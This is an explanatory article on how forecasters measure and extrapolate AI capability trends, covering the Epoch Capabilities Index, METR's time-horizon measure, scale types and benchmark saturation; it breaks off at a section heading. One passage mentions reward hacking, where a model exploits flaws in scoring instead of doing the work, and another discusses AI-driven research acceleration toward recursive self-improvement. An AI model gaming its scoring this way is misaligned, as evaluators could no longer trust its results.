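# Forecasting whether AI capabilities will keep improving for more than a year

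## What is being forecast when people ask whether AI will keep improving?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do in the future. Today these are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can write software, prove theorems or work through a long job on a computer. Their abilities have risen for years, and forecasters disagree about whether the rise will speed up, hold its pace, slow or stop. People who plan data centres or draft laws need forecasts for more than a year ahead. To make such a forecast, someone first has to decide what is supposed to improve, by how much, and who will check.

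### Benchmarks, the frontier and the trend

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. Researchers give the same set to each new model and compare the scores. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. It cannot fall, because a weaker new model does not change the record. A trend is the line or curve that an analyst fits to the frontier over time.

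Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation. The scores then stay near the maximum even if the models keep improving, so flat scores on one benchmark are poor evidence that AI has stopped improving.

Much of the current argument about the trend therefore relies on two broader measures. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale so that analysts can compare models from different years. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.

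METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. According to METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work unattended for two hours.

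Both measures were still rising in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both newer than Claude Fable 5, topped the ECI in November. That month, METR added much longer tasks to its suite and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Growth by a constant factor

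Here, "exponentially" means that the quantity grows by the same factor in every period of the same length. Suppose the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. It doubles three times in a year, reaching 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hours, and six times in two years, reaching 64 hours. After *t* months, the horizon is 2^(*t*/4) hours.

On an ordinary chart, this growth looks almost flat and then shoots up. The first year adds seven hours and the second adds 56, although the doubling time stays at four months. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. The same growth is then a straight line, and any change in the doubling time shows up as a bend.

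Epoch AI fits a straight line to the ECI on an ordinary axis rather than a logarithmic one, so a steady pace means gaining the same number of points each year.

### Four outcomes

Over the next one to three years, the frontier on any one measure can rise faster than before, keep its pace, slow down or reach a plateau. In a slowdown, the frontier still rises, but clearly more slowly. A plateau is a stretch of a year or more in which it stays about level. The minimum is a year because records come in jumps with gaps between them. In Epoch AI's data, for example, no model released between 9 June and 1 September 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, but twelve weeks is too short to count as a plateau.

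With the one-hour horizon from the example above, and with doubling times chosen for illustration, the four outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 3 months | 16 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |
| Same pace | 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Slowdown | 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 23 hours |
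| Plateau | none | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

"AI will keep improving" is true in the first three rows, even though the longest horizon among them after two years is 32 times the shortest. A forecaster who says only that has ruled out only a plateau. "AI progress will slow" is also too vague, since it would be true whether the horizon grew eightfold in two years or did not grow at all.

A forecast is more useful when it puts numbers on the outcomes, because readers can later check it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance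 of more than about 40. All of these figures would count as improvement, but they imply different rates. Growing from five hours to 15 in a year means doubling roughly every seven and a half months, a little slower than the old trend, while growing to 40 means doubling every four months, which is far faster.

Calling progress "faster" or "slower" also assumes a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of progress. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no such scale. If that is right, the four outcomes are well defined for the ECI or the time horizon, but not for AI capability in general.

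### Trends and events

Many forecasting questions are about whether an event will happen by a certain date, such as whether a company will release its next model before the end of June. The outcome leaves little room for dispute, because the release happens on a particular day and the company announces it. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so forecasts of a release that month were correct.

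The answer depends first on the start and end dates the analyst chooses. On Epoch AI's figures, the ECI record rose from 147.1 in mid-April 2025 to 150.3 in early October, a rate of just under 7 points a year. It then rose to 161.7 by late April 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year. A single line fitted to the records from September 2024 to June 2026 gives 14 points a year. An analyst could have reported a slowdown in October 2025, then a tripling of the pace based on the following half-year alone. Part of the difference is noise, since the uncertainty around a single model's score spans several points. The time horizon raises the same problem. Newsroom America gives its doubling time as four months, or three doublings a year, while Cotra's average for 2019 to 2025 is a little less than two doublings a year. She noted that the more recent pace might be faster.

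The choice of measure matters as much. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change of pace around September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Progress sped up on three of the four measures, the exception being a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI offers two explanations: models take that test without external tools, a set-up that recent training has neglected, and there is only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works best. The acceleration on them is real evidence of faster progress, but only weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically.

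An analyst must also decide whether to count unreleased models. The frontier is the best result of any model, but AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so outsiders mostly see the best results of released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that a chart including Anthropic's internal models plainly shows progress speeding up. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle.) He observes that a chart of only the company's public models could instead be read as showing a single jump, from the model Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

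These choices leave room for dispute long after the results are in. On 20 November 2026, METR published its updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and noted in the full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The next day the technology writer Ramez Naam criticised the whole family of charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own research work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A test by Epoch AI's own staff points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch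 AI's daily work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Models can fall short today and still be improving quickly, so Hong's result does not contradict the rising index. Naam's argument does challenge the growth rate, because he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

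To make sure a question can be settled, forecasters write resolution criteria, which fix in advance the measure, the dates and the source that will be used to settle it. The criteria turn a question about a trend into one about something like an event, such as whether a particular index will be above a given value on a given day. This makes the question clearer but narrower, and the index may not capture what people cared about when they asked.

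The largest omission may be abilities that no chart yet includes. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI systems could do at the time. The table does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Erdil grants that extrapolation often works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do passably. For tasks that it cannot do at all, he prefers to reason from their intrinsic difficulty, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. This method is less precise, and in his own illustration, estimates of the computing power needed to find a good enough learning algorithm span at least fifteen powers of ten.

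### Two meanings of "sustained autonomous improvement"

Some forecasts are narrower and concern whether AI will show sustained autonomous improvement. This phrase can mean growth in autonomous capability, which is what an AI system can complete without human help during the task. It can also mean AI-driven improvement, where the gains come from AI systems doing the research and engineering themselves.

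Either can happen without much of the other. Human engineers could build models that handle ever longer jobs alone while AI contributed nothing to the building. AI could also speed up research a good deal while people stayed in charge of it. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an arrangement of this kind. By OpenAI's measurements, it now has an automated "research intern". People give the system clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days, and direct it as it works. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

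The time horizon comes closest to measuring autonomous capability, but its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can score. In its November update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that autonomous capability will keep growing could therefore be right about programming but wrong about research planning.

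AI-driven improvement is even harder to define, because it combines a claim about speed with a claim about cause. AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than in a stated earlier period. How much of that acceleration is due to AI must be estimated separately. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires both progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and a plausible case that automation, rather than extra computing power, explains the difference. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most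 of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups its indicators into inputs such as the use of AI agents, the research process as staff experience it, and outputs such as experiments run and code changed. These figures can rise much faster than AI itself improves. OpenAI had cautioned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind such figures.

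Forecasters do not agree on a single measure for either meaning, and the word "sustained" adds a further claim. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, distinguishes the prediction that AI will soon automate AI research from the prediction that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings moved him strongly towards the first prediction but only moderately towards the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later on.

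## Is there a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress?

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows who was faster but not by how much. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a hundredth of a second, and the runner-up may have beaten third place by a minute. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal steps, so going from 1 °C to 2 °C is the same amount of warming as going from 2 °C to 3 °C. But 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale has equal steps and starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K. A scale with equal steps and a true zero is called a ratio scale. Length, weight and time in seconds are also measured on ratio scales.

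An analyst needs only a ranking to call one AI model better than another. Calling progress "accelerating" or "slowing" requires at least an interval scale, because it involves comparing gains between periods. Calling it exponential requires a ratio scale, because growth by a constant factor is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero.

Suppose the best model each year scores 10, then 20, then 30. Progress looks steady. If we square the scores, they become 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to accelerate. If we take base-10 logarithms instead, they become 1, 1.30 and 1.48, and progress seems to slow. All three scales rank the models in the same order, so if the data contain only that order, they can't show which description is right.

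A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale for counting right answers, but not necessarily for measuring ability. As Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, nobody would say that a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is 50% better at maths than one who gets four. A score can measure the size of a difference in ability only if the score is closely linked to whatever the test measures, and that is closely linked to what people care about. Looser links are enough to rank the pupils, since the one with six is probably the better mathematician. The links are tight enough in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed also helps in football, but it isn't linked tightly enough to footballing ability to measure how much better one player is than another.

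### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

Epoch AI intends equal steps on the ECI to mean equal progress. According to its *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope means progress has sped up or slowed down.

The index exists because a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is too difficult to distinguish OpenAI's first GPT model from GPT-2, while the older test WinoGrande is probably too easy to distinguish o1 from o3, two of the company's reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine such tests into one long scale. The method draws on item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty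 together, which education researchers use to compare students who sat different exams.

The central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In this role it is called the link function, because it links the gap between capability and difficulty to the expected score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it gives these values:

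| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Under the logistic function, models that score 50%, 73% and 88% are spaced one unit apart, even though the first gap is 23 percentage points and the second only 15. The function counts every multiplication of the odds by e, about 2.7, as the same gain.

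A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but only over a short range of the scale.

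Outside that stretch the curve is nearly flat, so a score there gives little information. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simplified model of the index. In it, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place an AI model at about 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one harder, both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B. So C is four units above A.

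In practice the scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It has also switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. One reason for the change was to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

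The equation does not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 2025 paper used a different convention, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. As with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, a gap that is twice as large as another stays twice as large under either convention. But because the zero is arbitrary, the ECI is an interval scale at best, and a model at 160 is not 60% better than one at 100.

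### Lewis's case against the intervals

Lewis argues that even the intervals are a product of the method, starting with the choice of link function. An analyst could replace the logistic function with a clipped linear one, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays there. The steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal under the logistic function, but under the clipped linear one the second is only two-thirds as large as the first. Ho and colleagues tried both, and Lewis notes that the two functions fit the data almost equally well, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of 0.864 for one and 0.868 for the other.

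With better data, forecasters can choose the scale empirically. Chess federations once assumed that players' performances follow a bell curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than this predicted, and the logistic function fitted these upsets better. The upsets occur in the tails, where one side is a heavy favourite. The corresponding scores on AI benchmarks are those close to 0% or 100%, which are noisy.

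Scores of exactly 100% also need special handling, because the statistical distribution in the current ECI cannot produce them. Epoch AI replaces them with 99.9% before fitting. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% puts a model's capability 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% puts it 4.6 units above. The choice of replacement value therefore affects the index, as Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

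Lewis considers the choice of function a fairly minor problem by itself. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of the index looks much the same if it uses only the ranks. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being stretched by its slope or shifted by its difficulty. Under that assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% must count as much as a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles, science questions or programming jobs, and Lewis sees no reason to expect that.

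Dropping the assumption leads to methods such as Mokken scaling, which recover only an order. Researchers could instead select benchmarks that all have the same slope and use the simpler Rasch model. Each one-unit increase would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, giving a true interval scale. But the scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which would be no more closely related to general capability than before.

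Benchmark makers design tests to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If models improve steadily but each new benchmark separates them over a narrower range of ability, scores on the new tests will climb faster than scores on the old ones did. An analyst can attribute this to steeper tests rather than faster-improving models, but only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape.

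Lewis applies this to the speed-up of 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, the ECI frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Over roughly the same period, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, all of which reasoning models do well. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when he removes a setting that pulls all slopes towards zero.

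He sees the same shift between kinds of task in METR's time horizon. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and the rest are longer jobs that require many such actions in a row. If a model completes single actions 90% of the time, and each success is independent of the others, it completes ten in a row 35% of the time. At 95% per action, it completes ten in a row 60% of the time. A small improvement on the short tasks therefore produces a large one on the long tasks, and the models' overall score starts to climb faster at about the point where the short tasks run out. The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but if both added tests at that point on which scores rise faster for the same improvement, their agreement is not independent confirmation that progress sped up.

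### One history on two axes

The ECI has risen in something close to a straight line since late 2024, which suggests steady improvement, while the time horizon has shot upwards. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Ho and colleagues had already found the conversion. In the units of their paper,

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

so adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 of their units a year. That multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, which is a doubling roughly every four months. On the current scale, Epoch AI put the exchange rate at about five ECI points per doubling when it launched the index.

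Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, which would make the logarithm of the time horizon a more natural measure of progress than the horizon itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in this one update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd.

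The ECI's intervals can also seem wrong. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They gave two explanations: OpenAI had released more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the later jump feel smaller, and the data on early models were sparse. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals were never guaranteed to match people's impressions.

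### How well does the argument hold up?

Ho and colleagues chose the simplest possible method to see whether it would be useful, and they do not claim that one number captures everything about a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, describes the work as an early attempt. They justify the method by its results. The ranking of models broadly matches users' experience. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation reproduces the actual scores with an average R² of 0.81. The capability estimates also predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Frontier capability also rises in a straight line over time, although the method uses no release dates.

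This is good evidence that the models differ along something like a common dimension, but much weaker evidence that the steps along it are equal. Plain rank order correlates at 0.97 with the ECI (an R² of about 0.94), so a scale that keeps only the models' order can follow the index more closely than the capability estimates follow the time horizon. Correlations of this size therefore cannot show whether the intervals are right. The straight line over time does not show this either, because a different link function or choice of tests might have produced a curve.

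Readers on LessWrong made a similar defence in comments on a copy of *General capability*. One argued that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that this partly validates the index, just as the same pattern in people supports IQ tests. Lewis agreed only that the index ranks models, so that a higher-scoring model can be expected to do better, but by an unknown amount. Another reader objected that taking the logarithm of the time horizon produces straight lines. Lewis replied that a straight line is convenient to draw but doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

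A third reader asked whether the exact shape of the curve usually matters if every relevant measure is improving quickly. It probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for better models at all, but it does to someone who has to distinguish a slowdown from an unchanged pace two years ahead.

Lewis's account of 2024 is less secure than his general point about intervals, and he calls it far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, and the fit may have allowed for that correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the ceiling on them. WeirdML was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that did not accelerate. Epoch AI built its WeirdML index with the same kind of logistic model as its mathematics index, which did accelerate, so the logistic function alone does not produce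 an acceleration. Lewis would expect no acceleration on WeirdML because it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, but the result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training has neglected that kind of test.

A more direct test would score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it and check whether the bend remains. Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks. He expected the smaller amount of data to hide a change of pace even if there had been one, so a negative result would have meant little.

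Adding more benchmarks may not help much. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, considers whether distortions would cancel out across an enormous collection of tasks. Its author doubts they would, but is unsure.

### What survives a change of scale

If Lewis is right that the data fix only the order of the models, anyone can relabel the scale with any function *g* that gives better models higher values. Some statements about progress stay true whichever function they choose.

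Relabelling *C* as *g*(*C*) doesn't change which of two models is better. It also doesn't change the date on which the frontier passes a threshold. If the frontier passes the level of some reference model in March, it passes the relabelled level in March too. And if the frontier has not moved between two dates on the original scale, it has not moved on any such relabelled scale.

The pace does not survive. If the frontier *C* follows a smooth curve, its rate of progress on the new scale is *g*′(*C*) × *C*′, where the dash marks a rate of change. For a smooth relabelling with *g*′ above zero, the new rate is zero exactly when the old one is. But the change in that rate is

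*g*″(*C*) × (*C*′)² + *g*′(*C*) × *C*″

and the first term can be positive or negative, depending on how *g* bends. It can outweigh the second and turn a slowdown into a speed-up, or the reverse.

For example, imagine a time horizon that grows by one hour a year for three years and then stops. At five points per doubling, an index like the ECI would record it like this:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
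|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Points above the start | 0 | 5 | 7.9 | 10 | 10 |

The yearly gain in hours is constant for three years, while the gain in points shrinks from 5 to 2.9 to 2.1, which most people would call a slowdown. Both rows show no gain in the fourth year.

Forecasting questions that use this result have to state how much movement still counts as level, and on which measure. In practice, a plateau means that the frontier stays about level, and whether it does depends on the scale. A gain of half an ECI point in a year is well within the noise, but at the same exchange rate it lengthens the time horizon by 7%. A flat line on a saturated benchmark does not count as a stop in this sense, because all models above the benchmark's ceiling get the same score, which no longer preserves their order.

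Changing the mix of benchmarks can also reverse the order of models, which a change of scale alone can't do. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. If progress stopped in one field and continued in another, an index could show either a stop or a rise, depending on how much weight each field had. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four separate abilities for this kind of reason.

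Claims about large changes of pace are safer than claims about small ones. Lewis concedes that people can roughly order some gaps without a formal scale. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, if the ECI frontier gained 14 points in one year and 1 point in the next, someone who called the pace steady would have to believe that the last point was worth as much as the previous 14 together. If the gain fell only from 14 points to 11, a slightly uneven scale could explain the fall even if the pace was steady.

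Forecasters can avoid the difficulty by predicting thresholds instead of rates. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly rather than collapsing them into a number, and comparing two models' outputs side by side to show how much has changed. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary, because people can see why a doubling of unemployment matters without converting it into something else. But those measures also differed from one another when he wrote in August 2026. AI companies' revenue was growing roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment was still hard to see.

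## How far can the length of tasks that AI completes serve as the measure?

An ECI score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other ECI scores. But METR's time horizon, the closest thing to a single measure of autonomous capability, is expressed in a familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach capability anchoring and cite an older example, the Lexile Framework for reading. The approach works only if tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI models, and only while the test includes enough tasks that the best models fail.

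### From timed experts to a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR first times people doing it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Typically, about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task length is two hours. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the suite have estimated lengths.

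METR then runs a model six times on each task through a scaffold. This is software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

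Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in minutes, and the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A more capable model has a higher *a*. The slope *b* shows how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b* and the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. For an imaginary model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

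| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | −2.4 | 8% |

This model's 50% time horizon is just over two hours, but its 80% time horizon is 26 minutes. METR publishes both measures, which have grown at very similar rates. It does not publish a 99% time horizon, which for this model would be about 38 seconds. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

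### What the number does not mean

A long task, in METR's sense, is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how much work an AI does, just as it doesn't measure how long the AI works unattended.

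The 50% is also an average across tasks, and models tend to succeed or fail consistently on any one task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

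An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a person's job for a day. METR times people who come to each task without background, so eight hours is what a new hire or a freelancer might need, and someone who knows the project could be much quicker. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it noted that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

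### How the first two versions compare

METR announced the measure on 19 March 2025, using 170 tasks, and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The two versions agree on the long-run pace but differ on the more recent one:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year at the version 1.1 rate |
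|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused the original results for the oldest models instead of retesting them. For the period since 2023, the uncertainty ranges overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones.

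The doubling time since 2023 came out a fifth shorter with version 1.1 of METR's task suite because the estimates for existing models changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These changes came mainly from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and the change of testing software made only a small difference. New and revised tasks make up just over half of the suite, and METR thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

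Estimates for a single model also change. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. Later the same month, version 1.1 of METR's estimates put it at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under three hours to about twelve. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

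### Running out of hard tasks

Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the other lengths. The extra tasks still narrowed the uncertainty at the top. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote that she did not take the figure literally, because the task suite was nearly saturated and it was very hard to tell models of that strength apart. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

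The equation shows why the estimates became so vague. Suppose an older model has a true time horizon of 64 hours and a newer one has 128, both with a slope of 0.6, and for simplicity that all 31 long tasks take people 16 hours. The older model has a 77% chance of passing each task and should pass about 24. The newer one has an 86% chance and should pass about 27. Its time horizon is twice as long, but it passes only about three more tasks, and that difference might only reflect which tasks METR happened to choose. Another doubling, to 256 hours, would add about two more passes.

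Saturation can therefore hide a speed-up, because a model that has improved far more than usual scores only slightly better than one that has improved by the usual amount. It can also hide a plateau. If models stopped improving, an analyst could blame their flat scores on the shortage of hard tasks. Faulty tasks make this worse. If most of the remaining failures come from confusing instructions or broken scoring, scores will stay level however much the models improve.

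Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours. If we treat that figure as exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a doubling every three weeks. This range overstates the uncertainty about the gain between the two models, because both attempted the same tasks and the interval also accounts for how the result might differ on a completely different set. Still, a single measurement near the limit of what the tasks can measure gives little information about how fast models are improving.

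### The November 2026 update

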